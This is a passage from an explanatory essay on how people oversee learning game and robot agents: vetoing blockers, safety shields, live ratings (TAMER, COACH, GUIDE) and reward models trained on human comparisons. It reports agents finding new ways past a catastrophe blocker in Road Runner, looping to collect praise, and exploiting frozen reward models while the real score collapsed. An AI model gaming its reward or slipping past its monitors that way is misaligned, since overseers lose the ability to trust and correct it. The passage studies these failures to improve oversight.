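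A blocker that prevented every death on Level 1 would also have prevented the exploit. The first full attempt seemed to work at first, and the agent died very rarely early in training. After 16 million frames, however, the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. Videos showed that the blocker was still stopping the usual exploit, but the agent had found a new one. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right corner and waited there for the coyote to kill it. The bird looks different in that position, which is presumably why the blocker didn't stop the fatal moves. In preliminary experiments, the agent had found other ways past an earlier blocker.

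The agent tried moves partly at random and repeated whatever earned points, so any death that the blocker missed could become a habit, even if the agent had no information about the blocker. This is a much harder test than checking a classifier on recorded play, because the agent keeps producing new situations and favours those in which the classifier's mistakes earn it points. The reward for dying cannot fully explain the blocker's failures, though, since the Pong blocker held up against an agent trained to seek out the forbidden zone. The danger also varies more in the bird's game, where the bird can die in many places, than in Pong, where it always looks much the same.

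The researchers searched the blocker's 20,000 training frames for wrong labels, spent 20 minutes correcting them, and retrained the blocker. The death rate fell 20-fold, from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, so labelling errors had probably caused some of the blocker's mistakes. The repair was quick, but somebody first had to notice the rising death rate and watch the videos, long after human supervision was supposed to have ended.

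Some newer blockers are designed for situations unlike those in their training data. They use a *world model*, a network that predicts what will happen after an action. Its predictions can be badly wrong in situations it has never encountered, so a blocker that relies on it may let a dangerous action through. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained several predictors and treated strong disagreement between them as a danger in itself. In one test, a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one.

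| Safeguard | Runs that failed | Runs that timed out | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Learned filter that ignores uncertainty | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Filter that treats uncertainty as danger | 20% | 8% | 38% |

The corner in Road Runner seems like the kind of case this approach could catch. But the robot test was easier in one respect, because the robot's policy had finished training and had no incentive to get past the filter. Even so, a fifth of the runs failed, and the filter overrode more than a third of the robot's actions.

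Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measured this trade-off in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*. A planning program steered a ball through a maze with a randomly placed block, and a filter checked each action for collisions. The researchers set the filter's threshold to accept at most 2% of dangerous actions. One version of the filter, which used the same compressed description of the scene as the planner, refused 30% of the safe actions. When the researchers tightened the limit to 0.2%, it refused 67%.

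This filter accepted only 1.8% of all dangerous actions, but 15% of those that were dangerous because of the block. The camera image showed the block, but the compressed description left it out, so changing the threshold could not help the filter tell a clear path from a blocked one. The researchers then trained a separate network on safety labels alone. At the same 2% limit, the new filter accepted 3% of the actions made dangerous by the block and refused 16% of the safe actions.

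With a filter of this second kind, the planner reached 72% of the achievable goals, the same as with no filter, while the share of runs ending in a collision fell from 48% to 7%. With the first kind, it reached only 39%. A supervisor checking a blocker should therefore look at its misses separately for each kind of danger, because a good average can hide a kind that the blocker hardly ever catches.

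### What a blocker costs in human time

Saunders and colleagues give a simple formula for the time a person must spend watching:

C = t_human × ρ × N_cat

Here t_human is the time the person takes over each observation, and N_cat is the number of catastrophes the blocker needs in its training data. The ratio ρ is the number of observations the person must watch for each catastrophe that the agent attempts. In Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 120 and 166:

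0.8 s × 166 × 120 = 15,936 s ≈ 4.4 hours

The cost was this low because a new agent kept trying to enter the forbidden zone. After about 200,000 frames it had mostly learned not to, and ρ had risen to around 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent that was already this careful, the watching would have taken far longer:

0.8 s × 100,000 × 120 = 9,600,000 s ≈ 111 days

That is 111 days without a break, or 333 eight-hour working days, to train a blocker for one strip of the screen. A more careful agent takes longer to supervise this way, because the person spends nearly all the time approving good moves.

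Vetoes can make useful examples scarce. In Space Invaders the agent starts on the left, and after several vetoes for shooting the left barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier. For many games it didn't pass under the other two barriers, so the human couldn't label shots at them. The researchers estimated that waiting for enough examples would take 70 hours, so they started some games with the agent in the centre or on the right. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) describes a more extreme case in a landing task. An agent trained with one algorithm avoided interventions by never going near the ground, while an agent trained with another learned to land.

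Even so, training a blocker takes a person much less time than watching throughout. In the 2018 version of their paper, Saunders and colleagues report that a person labelled about 40,000 frames of Space Invaders in four hours, while the agent needed five million frames to reach its final level of performance. At that rate, watching all of them would take 500 hours. (The paper gives 125 hours, but that is the number of four-hour sessions.) The saving depends on the catastrophes appearing early. In Montezuma's Revenge, which has many rooms, an agent of that time might have needed 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge to fall from. Saunders and colleagues estimated that overseeing it would take a person at least a year, and concluded that their method would not scale to other Atari games.

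One way to reduce the human effort is to learn from fewer catastrophes. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, asked a person only to watch a robot's runs and stop any that became unsafe. Their system stores the state in which each unsafe run ended. When the robot later gets close enough to one of these states, the system raises an alert, which can trigger a fallback such as making a drone hover.

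The system uses the stored failures to set the alert distance, which is how close counts as "close enough". In the simplest version, it measures the distance from each of the N failures to its nearest neighbour among the others, and sorts these distances from smallest to largest. If the user accepts a miss rate of ε, the alert distance is the one at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. With 25 failures and an accepted miss rate of 20%, this gives 26 × 0.8 = 20.8, so the system uses the 21st distance. A new failure is equally likely to fall at any position in this ranking, so on average the system will miss no more than 20% of new failures.

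In one simulation, a drone that didn't know where the obstacles were crashed in 52% of its runs, so a person would need to watch only about 48 runs to collect 25 failures. A refined version of the system, which also used the safe runs, then prevented every collision in 50 test runs. But 25 failures cannot guarantee a miss rate below 1/26, or about 4%, and guaranteeing a rate of one in 1,000 would take 999 failures. The guarantee also assumes that new failures resemble the old ones. This is reasonable for a drone whose policy stays the same, but the Road Runner agent kept learning and began to die in new ways.

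A learned program can also take over much of the correcting while the agent is still learning. *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes one that steps in when a robot arm stops making progress and supplies its own corrective actions. In the paper's tasks, human interventions fell from 34% of the robot's steps to 15%, and the average success rate rose from 81% to 88%. The program saves human time, but the results do not show whether it would miss fewer catastrophes than a blocker.

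Saunders and colleagues also suggested calling the person only when the agent nears a dangerous or unfamiliar situation. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) presents an algorithm that asks for help in unfamiliar states.

### Mistakes that come too early for a veto

All three designated catastrophes were what Saunders and colleagues call *locally avoidable*, meaning that the agent could still prevent them by changing course at the last moment. The Pong paddle can move up just before it enters the forbidden zone, and the Space Invaders agent can hold its fire. A last-moment change often can't prevent the loss of a point in Pong. Suppose the ball will arrive in 10 frames and the paddle needs 15 to reach it. The agent will lose the point whatever it does now, and the last useful veto would have come at least five frames ago. The mistake may have come hundreds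 of frames earlier, when the agent returned the ball badly or drifted to the wrong side.

A veto changes only the current action, so it can't undo the earlier mistake. To prevent that mistake, the supervisor would have had to recognise a losing position well before it looked like one, which takes skill at the game. Saunders and colleagues expected their method to be more useful for locally avoidable catastrophes, those that can be prevented by changing an action just beforehand. Their success in Pong and Space Invaders is little evidence that the method would prevent other kinds.

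Recent *shields*, programs that check each proposed action against a safety requirement and step in when an action fails, try to solve this by looking further ahead. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) tested such a shield on the Atari game Seaquest. The player's submarine rescues divers but has limited oxygen, which it can replenish only at the surface. If the submarine is too deep when its oxygen runs low, no single move can save it.

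Goodall and Belardinelli train one policy to score points and a second, backup policy only to stay safe. When the first policy proposes an action, a world model simulates taking that action and then following the backup policy for a fixed number of steps. The shield uses several of these simulations to estimate how likely the agent is to break a rule. If the risk is too high, the backup policy chooses the action instead. The shield therefore rejects a move that the backup policy couldn't reliably recover from, even if the danger is still some way off.

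In one experiment, the submarine had to avoid enemies, never run out of oxygen and surface only when carrying a diver. In another, it had to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. In both experiments, the shielded agent scored higher than the methods it was compared with and seldom broke the rules. The second experiment is more informative, because the rules in the first were so close to ordinary good play that even an unconstrained agent rarely broke them.

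Training this shield doesn't require a person to watch thousands of frames, but someone has to write the rules, and a program has to detect when the agent breaks them. Running out of oxygen is easy to detect, but a move that merely looks reckless is harder. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) combines the two approaches. A classifier learns from labelled examples what counts as a failure, and a world model predicts which actions lead to one. The labels could in principle come from a person's judgments. But the predictions are only as good as the world model, which is also a weakness of the Seaquest shield.

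Another way to look ahead is to judge a whole stretch of play at once. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) had an agent cross a simulated city by choosing stretches such as "drive up to the next intersection". A stretch is safe only if every move in it is safe, so small risks add up. Fifty moves that are each 99% safe have only a 61% chance of all being safe (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61). A shield that checks one move at a time would not account for this. The agent learned from experience to estimate how safe each stretch was, and became less likely to choose the dangerous ones.

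On the larger of two maps, this reduced violations by 87% compared with an agent that chose among the same stretches without a shield. When the researchers trained the safety estimates beforehand, violations fell almost to zero. On the other map, the agent had to repeat its previous move 30% of the time, so it could not rely on stopping at the last moment and had to turn away from pedestrians early. In both cases, the researchers assumed that the safety rules were correct and the agent's sensors made no errors.

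## Rating play as it happens: hide-and-seek with GUIDE

A veto stops one bad move but gives the agent no information about how good its other moves were. A supervisor can provide that information by rating the play as it happens, for instance with one key for "good" and another for "bad". Researchers call these ratings *evaluative feedback*. They indicate how good the behaviour was but don't specify what to do instead. The supervisor has to recognise good play but doesn't have to be able to play well. The agent, however, has to work out which of its moves a rating refers to and what the rating means.

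### Learning what a person approves of

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced TAMER, the method in which an agent takes whichever action it predicts the person will rate highest. The agent ignores the game's score and learns its predictions, Ĥ(s,a), from ratings alone. When a rating h arrives, the agent compares it with the prediction:

error = h − Ĥ(s,a)

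It then adjusts Ĥ to make this error smaller. If the person presses nothing, the agent leaves Ĥ unchanged, because the person may have looked away or may be satisfied. The predictions only have to put the actions in the right order, even if they don't match the person's ratings exactly.

The agent also doesn't need to try moves at random. If the person keeps disapproving of an action, its predicted rating eventually drops below that of some other action, and the agent tries that one. This fails when the person doesn't know about a good action.

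Nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris. After two practice runs, their agents cleared about 66 lines per game by the third game. Sarsa, a standard algorithm that learns from the score, reached only about 30 lines after hundreds of games. Other programs eventually did far better. One cleared about 586,000 lines per game, but it needed 3,000 games to do so and had learned almost nothing in the first 500. Most of the human trainers had stopped rating by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further, though the agents kept what they had learned.

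### Sharing out a late rating

The Tetris agent placed less than one piece per second, so people could rate each placement. Knox and Stone also used Mountain Car, in which a car has to rock back and forth between two hills until it is fast enough to reach the top. The Mountain Car agent acted every 150 milliseconds, so by the time a person had seen an action and pressed a key, the agent had taken several more.

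Knox and Stone assumed that each rating was meant for a single action and came between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds after it, with every delay in that range equally likely. An action's *credit* is the probability that it was the one the person meant:

credit = (time the action spent inside the 0.2–0.6 second window) / 0.4 seconds

If the person presses the key just as one action ends, the credit works out as follows.

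| When the action took place, before the key press | Time inside the window | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.15 s | None | 0 |
| 0.15 to 0.30 s | 0.10 s | 0.25 |
| 0.30 to 0.45 s | 0.15 s | 0.375 |
| 0.45 to 0.60 s | 0.15 s | 0.375 |
| 0.60 to 0.75 s | None | 0 |

Suppose the rating is +1, and the agent had predicted 0.2, 0.4 and 0 for the three actions that receive credit, from the most recent to the oldest. Its prediction for the whole stretch is the weighted sum:

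0.25 × 0.2 + 0.375 × 0.4 + 0.375 × 0 = 0.2

The error is therefore 0.8. If the agent corrects a tenth of the error each time, and the model stores a separate number for each action, each of the three predictions rises by 0.1 × 0.8 × its credit. The increases are 0.02, 0.03 and 0.03.

If the person meant to praise the action from 0.4 seconds ago, the action before it has received just as much praise by mistake. Over many ratings these errors tend to cancel out, because different actions come before and after a good one each time. But if the same bad move always comes just before a good one, the agent may keep crediting both.

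### Fifteen minutes of bowling

The original TAMER used simple models that could not learn from raw images. Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, replaced them with a neural network and tested it on Atari Bowling. Before any human rated the play, they trained most of the network to compress game images and then froze that part. They then used the ratings to train only the remaining 2,000 or so weights.

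Nine people each practised for ten minutes and then trained a new agent for 15 minutes. They gave around 1,000 ratings per session. Each rating changed the network immediately, and the agent also kept learning from stored ratings, so it could use each one many times.

Bowling needed a much longer window for credit, from 0.2 to 4 seconds before each rating. People usually waited to see how many pins fell, and the pins fell two to four seconds after the throw or spin that mattered. At 20 frames per second, a single rating covered 76 frames, and the ball was just rolling in most of them. This still worked better than putting most of the credit on the last second.

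After seven minutes the agents scored higher on average than the people training them, and after 15 minutes they outscored a professional game tester. Six of the nine people trained an agent that beat them. Two standard algorithms that learned from the score failed to learn a useful policy even after 50 to 100 million steps. But Warnell and colleagues tested only bowling, which suits ratings unusually well because the score arrives rarely and anyone can see whether a throw was good.

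### Looping for praise

TAMER agents consider only the rating they expect for the next action, which amounts to setting the discount factor γ to 0. An agent that plans ahead tries to collect as much praise as possible over time. In the lava maze, pacing back and forth brought such an agent more praise than leaving.

Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, showed that this is a practical problem, because people are generous with praise. Of 46 people who had trained agents in Tetris and Mountain Car, 45 had given more praise than punishment, and the other had given equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers had agents that couldn't clear ten lines per game, and they too mostly gave praise.

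Suppose a person gives 0.5 for every move that looks sensible, and the agent can walk in a circle without losing this praise. If it reaches the exit, the game ends and so do the ratings. Finishing therefore costs the agent all the praise it could have collected afterwards:

0.5γ + 0.5γ² + 0.5γ³ + … = 0.5γ/(1 − γ)

The bonus the person gives for finishing has to be larger than this. With γ = 0.9, it must exceed 4.5, or nine ordinary ratings. With γ = 0.99, it must exceed 49.5, or 99 ratings. With γ = 1, no finite bonus is enough.

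Knox and Stone trained new agents to maximise the praise predicted by models of 19 people's ratings from the Mountain Car experiment. With γ = 1, every agent got the worst possible result, never reaching the top before time ran out. With γ = 0.99, 18 of the 19 did. The researchers watched five of the γ = 1 agents, and all five went round in loops. The failing agents generally collected more predicted praise than the successful ones, so a supervisor who tracked only the praise would have thought training was going well.

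The people in that experiment had trained agents that looked only at the next rating, and might have rated a far-sighted agent differently. Knox and Stone therefore ran a second experiment, in which 42 people trained agents with different discount factors to cross a small grid. Success again fell as the discount factor rose. In 35 of the 42 cases, the learned model of the person's ratings contained at least one loop that earned more praise than punishment. Some people tried to adapt by punishing more, but half of those who gave mostly punishment still created such a loop.

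Setting γ to 0 avoids the loops, but the agent then learns which moves the person likes without learning what they are for, so it can't find a new route if someone blocks the usual one. Knox and Stone (2014) instead let the task continue after the agent reached the goal. Finishing then no longer cut off the praise, and their agents could learn successfully while planning ahead. But their *Framing reinforcement learning from human reward* reports that generous ratings caused trouble again when the agent mostly updated its estimates for situations close to its current one. An agent in a large game would probably have to learn that way, since it can't keep revisiting every possible situation.

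### Praise as a comment on progress

The two experiments in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* supported the view that people use ratings to comment on individual actions. People may not intend these ratings as a reward for the agent to collect.

TAMER is compatible with this, but it assumes that a person always rates the same action in the same situation the same way. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested that assumption in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. They asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing green squares. The dog's behaviour was scripted. In the first two rounds it was bad, alright or good, depending on the group. In the third round every dog took the same acceptable but roundabout route, and the researchers compared the groups' ratings of its first step on a scale from −50 to 50.

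| What the dog had done before | Average rating of the same step |
|---|---|
| Bad: walked straight through the green squares | +9.8 |
| Alright: avoided them by the roundabout route | −18.3 |
| Good: avoided them by the shortest route | −10.8 |

People praised the step when it was an improvement and criticised it when it wasn't. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore proposed that a rating estimates the *advantage* of an action:

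A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

Here Q(s,a) is the action value from the lava maze, and V(s) is the return the agent can expect if it acts as it usually does. At the junction, the agent can waste a move by bumping into the wall on the left. For an agent that always walks into the lava, V is −200. The bump delays the lava by one move, so its value is 0.9 × −200 = −180 and its advantage is +20, which deserves praise. For an agent that always takes the safe path, V is 0.73 and the bump is worth 0.66, so its advantage is −0.07, which deserves mild criticism. An agent's habits have an advantage of zero, so a person who rated moves by their advantage would stop praising an agent for going round in circles.

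The dog experiment only partly fits this account. A dog that repeats its usual route has an advantage of zero, yet people gave it −18.3. They seem to have also been punishing the lack of progress.

MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm called COACH on this idea. It has no model of the person's ratings and adjusts the policy directly:

Δθ = α × f × ∇ log π(s,a)

The policy π gives the probability of each action, θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, f is the rating, and α sets the size of the change. The gradient, ∇, gives the direction to change θ to make the action more likely. A positive rating makes the action more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. If the person gives no rating, the policy stays the same.

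Researchers tested COACH on a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. To allow for the trainer's reaction time, the program applied each rating to the action taken six steps (about 0.2 seconds) earlier, and gave gradually less credit to the actions before that. An ordinary rating lost half its strength over about half a second. A special rating of +4 faded slowly enough to reinforce several minutes of behaviour, so the trainer could praise a whole sequence.

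With COACH, the robot learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. A TAMER version learned only the three simpler ones and tended to forget earlier lessons. TAMER trains the robot to predict the person's ratings, so weak praise can lower the predicted rating for a good action. Suppose several quick presses have taught the robot to expect a rating of 5 for staying still, and it expects 2 for moving forward. If the person then praises it once for staying, with a rating of 1, the prediction for staying falls towards 1 and the robot may start to move. The researchers produced this failure consistently. However, the only trainer was one of the researchers, who knew how to give the kind of ratings that COACH expects.

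### Ten minutes with GUIDE

Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) recruited 50 adults with no knowledge of the games or the algorithm for *GUIDE*, the largest study of live ratings up to that time. Participants rated the agent's play by moving a mouse pointer along a scale from bad to good, without pressing keys or clicking. The system read the pointer's position as a continuous rating between −1 and 1, collecting about 1,200 ratings in ten minutes.

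The agents played three games, including a modified version of Atari Bowling. In Find Treasure, the agent searched a maze for treasure and saw only the parts it had already explored. In hide-and-seek, it chased an opponent that followed fixed rules and ran away when the agent came near. The playing field was a square with a C-shaped barrier in the middle, according to Duke Pratt School of Engineering's *Training AI through Human Interactions Instead of Datasets* (2024). Each search or chase lasted at most 15 seconds.

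GUIDE treats a rating as a reward and adds it to the reward from the game:

total reward = human rating + game reward

GUIDE also uses γ = 0.99, the value at which praise loops ruined nearly all the Mountain Car agents. The two maze games happen to prevent this because the agent loses 1 point per step and a rating adds at most 1. It therefore cannot gain points by circling for praise, but it earns 10 for reaching the target. A developer who used GUIDE in a game without such a penalty would have to watch for loops.

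To deal with late ratings, Zhang and colleagues shifted every rating back by one second in the maze games and two seconds in Bowling. They chose these delays by trying the system themselves and used the same delays for everyone.

While a participant rated the agent, a second network learned to predict the ratings. After ten minutes the person stopped, and this network rated the agent for another ten. In two published examples of play it had not trained on, the network gave slightly negative ratings to a stretch without success and slightly positive ones to a stretch that ended at the target. Two examples are weak evidence of how well it imitates a person. As with the blocker in Road Runner, an agent that trains on the network's ratings for long enough could find and exploit its mistakes.

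In Bowling, all the methods performed about equally well. In the maze games, agents trained by the 15 participants who scored best on cognitive tests had success rates up to 30% higher than the same learning algorithm without ratings, and reached its level in half the time. (Duke's announcement describes the 30% as a gain over other human-guided methods.) These agents also did up to 50% better than an updated version of Deep TAMER. With all 50 participants, the agents still clearly beat the algorithm without ratings, and led Deep TAMER by up to 40 percentage points.

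GUIDE's agents also learned from the game's reward and Deep TAMER's didn't, so comparing the two reveals little about how best to interpret a rating. GUIDE wasn't compared with COACH. The researchers also tested an agent with a detailed reward written by experts, which rewarded it for exploring and then for getting closer to the target. They treated its results as an upper bound, and the agents trained by the best participants came close to it. Ratings are therefore most useful when nobody can write such a reward. They seem to have helped partly by improving exploration. After two minutes of ratings, the agents uncovered the maze faster than those without ratings, although the difference disappeared with further training.

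The cognitive tests, which participants took before the training sessions, measured reflexes, visual alignment, the ability to predict a moving ball's position, and three kinds of spatial reasoning. Participants with higher scores tended to train better agents, and the two best predictors were scores for mentally rotating shapes and for judging which shapes fit together. Participants with faster reflexes tended to get better results in hide-and-seek, perhaps because their ratings matched the right moves more closely.

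The overall link was statistically significant (p = 0.001), but its strength is unclear because the published correlation coefficient, 7.522, must be an error. A correlation cannot exceed 1. Each test had only six trials. More attentive people might have done better at both the tests and the training, so the results don't show that spatial ability itself makes someone a better supervisor.

### When the same play gets different ratings

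In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) re-examined the ratings from those 50 people and found that moments far apart in a session often received very different ratings even when the agent was doing almost exactly the same thing. They suggest that people reward an agent for exploring at first and later expect it to head for the target, which resembles what happened with the virtual dog. Tiredness or lapses of attention could also contribute to the differences.

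A person's ratings can shift over time, which is a problem for a stand-in that learns them as fixed numbers. Suppose a person rates exploring +0.6 in the first minute and −0.2 in the eighth, and standing still +0.1 and −0.7 at the same times. The person prefers exploring throughout, but the raw numbers are misleading because early standing still has a higher rating than late exploring.

Pref-GUIDE compares only ratings from the same five seconds. Ten consecutive ratings make 45 pairs, and for each pair it records which piece of play was rated higher. If the two ratings differ by less than 5% of the scale, it counts them as equal. A new stand-in then learns to predict these preferences, much as other systems learn from people's comparisons of recorded clips.

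Ji and Chen trained agents with the new stand-in for 15 minutes in Bowling and 50 minutes in each maze game. With ratings from the 15 best scorers on the cognitive tests, the stand-in beat GUIDE in all three games. With ratings from all 50 people, it did slightly worse than GUIDE in Find Treasure, so comparing ratings within a short window could not make up for poor ratings.

In a second version, each person's stand-in votes on every pair of clips, and a final model learns from the share of votes each clip gets. This version gave the best results, and it worked about as well with all 50 people as with the best 15. In both maze games it beat the reward written by experts. But 50 people rating for ten minutes each adds up to more than eight hours for one game, longer than the four and a half hours of vetoes used to train a blocker. Ji and Chen also reused old ratings, so nobody was watching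 these agents during the later training to correct them if they went wrong.

### Larger games and larger agents

Neither GUIDE nor Pref-GUIDE used a current commercial game or a large pretrained agent. Their agents used small networks and learned each game from scratch. An earlier study, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), compared a deep-network version of COACH with the original and with Deep TAMER in Minecraft, a commercial game, where the agents had to learn from raw images and human ratings.

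Matching ratings to actions would be harder in a larger game. All these methods rely on a person being able to judge a move within a few seconds. In StarCraft II, the effects of a poor decision about what to build may not appear for several minutes, and by then the agent has made hundreds of other choices. Knox and Stone identified delayed results as an open problem for TAMER in 2009.

A large pretrained agent might be easier to correct in one respect, because it already represents the game in a useful way. Deep TAMER had a similar advantage on a smaller scale, since most of its network was frozen and the ratings trained only the rest. But, as with vetoes, a supervisor might have to watch a skilled agent for much longer than ten minutes to find enough to criticise.

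## Marking recorded play, and taking over: DeepMind's Playhouse

A supervisor who rates live play has to respond within seconds of the play. A supervisor who works from a recording can pause, go back and see how a move turned out before judging it. That judgment cannot change the recorded game, and it affects later games only if somebody trains an agent on it. A supervisor who takes over changes the game at once, but has to play in the agent's place.

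DeepMind used both methods in the Playhouse, a simulated house where people gave an agent tasks in plain language. Its method for learning from recordings grew out of earlier experiments with Atari games.

### Choosing the better of two clips

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained Atari agents without giving them the game's score. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's play. For each pair, they chose the better clip, called the two equal, or skipped the pair if they couldn't compare them. The researchers asked for comparisons because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently.

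A *reward model*, here a neural network, learned to predict these choices. It gives a number to each moment of play, and a clip's score is the sum of its numbers. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, turns two scores into a probability:

P(person prefers A to B) = e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

If clip A scores 2 and clip B scores 1, this gives

e² / (e² + e¹) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) ≈ 0.73

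so the model predicts that a person will choose A about 73% of the time. Only the difference between the scores matters, and scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 73%.

Training adjusts the network so that the choices people made become more probable. The scores change only a little if the person chooses A, but the adjustment is 2.7 times as large if they choose B, which had a predicted probability of 27%. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the predicted probability of A from 73% to about 71% and limits the effect of a careless answer.

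A standard learning algorithm then trains the agent to collect as much predicted reward as possible, instead of points. The agent plays and trains while people compare clips of its recent play and the reward model learns from their answers.

The contractors made about 5,500 comparisons for each of seven Atari games, typically taking three to five seconds for each. No experiment took more than about five hours of human time, and the contractors saw less than 1% of the agent's play. Most of the agents improved substantially, though they often did worse than agents trained on the real score. In the racing game Enduro, however, people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car, which an agent rarely manages by chance, and their agent beat the same algorithm trained on the score. In Q*bert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

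Comparisons can also give an agent a new goal. The researchers made about 1,300 comparisons in Enduro to teach the agent to stay level with other cars instead of passing them. It did this for much of the race, although changes in the background confused it. The game doesn't score driving alongside other cars, so without a reward model, a supervisor would have had to write a new reward function.

### Agents that exploit the reward model

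A reward model is reliable only for the kind of play that people have judged. Christiano and colleagues tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training, when the agent still played badly. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to win any, and the rallies never ended.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) examined the problem more closely in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They trained agents on nine games using both comparisons and recordings of an expert player. They then froze the reward model from a successful run and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The new agent should have learned more easily, because its reward model was fully trained from the start.

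It did not do significantly better in any game, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The predicted reward kept rising while the real score collapsed, so a developer who watched only the predicted reward would have seen steady improvement. In most of the experiments, a program that knew the true score had made the comparisons, so even accurate judgments can leave loopholes. One reason is that a reward model often gets the timing of a reward slightly wrong, and in some games an agent can exploit this.

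Fresh judgments during training largely solved the problem. Once an agent uses an exploit often, it starts to appear in the clips, people choose the other clip, and the reward model learns to score the exploit lower. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation only with frozen reward models. With fresh judgments, they still saw temporary drops in the real score while the predicted reward rose, especially when some judgments were wrong.

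The full schedule used 6,800 comparisons, which is about nine hours of work at 750 an hour. They were spread over 50 million steps of training, which would take more than 900 hours to watch. But the human judges worked through new clips only about every six hours, and the agent took about 1.2 million steps in between. An exploit could therefore go uncorrected for about six hours. That delay is acceptable in an Atari game that nobody else is playing, but much too long on a public server.

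Fresh judgments are less likely to help when the person's own habits cause the problem. In Montezuma's Revenge, the judge penalised dying, although the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, the judge favoured clips in which the agent hit the ball, so the agent sometimes benefited from missing the ball and getting an easy hit after the restart. The judge also tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to explore in a particular direction. This trapped some agents in repetitive behaviour, much as generous live ratings led the Mountain Car agents to go round in loops.

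Plain mistakes mattered less. People mislabelled 5–10% of the pairs, and only Montezuma's Revenge suffered much from errors at that rate.

### Five million marks in the Playhouse

The Playhouse has several rooms of furniture and toys, which change places from one game to the next. One player, the *setter*, asks questions or sets tasks such as putting a toy duck on a shelf. The other, the *solver*, tries to do what the setter asks. A programmer cannot easily write a reward for this, because there are countless ways to phrase a request and to carry it out.

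In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) first trained an agent to imitate human solvers. According to DeepMind's *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022), agents that skip this stage move at random and talk nonsense, so it is very hard to give them useful feedback. People then played five-minute games with the agent as solver, and raters reviewed the recordings.

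The raters scrolled back and forth through the video and clicked wherever the agent had made progress or a mistake. If the task was to put an orange duck on a bedroom shelf, they marked picking up the duck as positive and wandering into another room as negative. Altogether they made 5.1 million marks on about 365,000 five-minute games, or about 14 per game.

Two Playhouse games are difficult to compare, because the rooms, the objects and the tasks all differ. Abramson and colleagues therefore compared moments from the same game. Their reward model gives each moment a score U, based on everything that has happened in the game so far. A positive mark between two moments means that the later one is better, and the model predicts this with the probability

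P(later moment is better) = 1 / (1 + e^−(U(later) − U(earlier)))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula in another form. If picking up the duck raises U from 1 to 2, the probability is again 73%. A negative mark means the earlier moment was better. If positive and negative marks both fall between two moments, the model ignores that pair.

The agent's reward at each step is the change in U:

reward = U(next moment) − U(this moment)

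Picking up the duck then earns 1. If the agent drops it and U falls back to 1, the agent loses 1, so it gains nothing by picking up the duck repeatedly. The potentials in the lava maze prevented pacing in the same way, but the protection is weaker here because U depends on the whole game so far and may not return to its old value when the duck is back on the floor.

To train the agent on these rewards, a program recreated the rooms from recorded games and replayed the setter's part while the agent acted freely. The agent could then practise without a person present, but the replayed setter couldn't answer its questions or react to its mistakes. The agent also continued to train on recordings of human solvers.

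In new live games, people judged the resulting agent successful 89% of the time. That was 93% of the human success rate, and significantly higher than the rate for the agent that had only learned to imitate. When the task was to put one object next to another, learning from the marks roughly doubled the success rate.

Abramson and colleagues also tried two alternatives to the marks. They built an imitation agent more than twice as large, but it still did worse than the agent trained with the marks on 162 difficult situations taken from earlier games. They trained another agent on hand-written rewards for six simple tasks. It did well on those tasks but struggled when people gave it their own instructions.

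The clearest before-and-after figures are for building towers. After each round of marks, the team trained a new agent, had people play with it, and marked the new recordings too.

| Solver | Success at building towers |
|---|---|
| Agent trained only to imitate | 28% |
| Agent after one round of marks | 57% |
| Agent after two rounds of marks | 72% |
| Human players | 61% |

The second round probably helped partly because raters could mark mistakes the improved agent was still making. But it also added 66,000 games to the first round's 55,000, so some of the gain may come from having more data.

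These corrections lasted, since the finished agents played without anyone marking them. But they were slow and did not help the person whose game had gone wrong. Abramson and colleagues also warn that raters tend to judge what is happening at that moment. An agent may then avoid a step that raters have often marked as a mistake, even when it is the only way to reach a later goal. For example, an agent might refuse to take apart a crooked tower to rebuild it.

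### Naming a better move

An agent given a negative mark still has to discover what it should have done. In *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2024) let a labeller supply the answer. A program selects short segments of the agent's recent play, each 25 steps long in Atari. The labeller picks a moment when the agent chose badly and selects a better action from a list, or passes the segment if nothing needs correcting.

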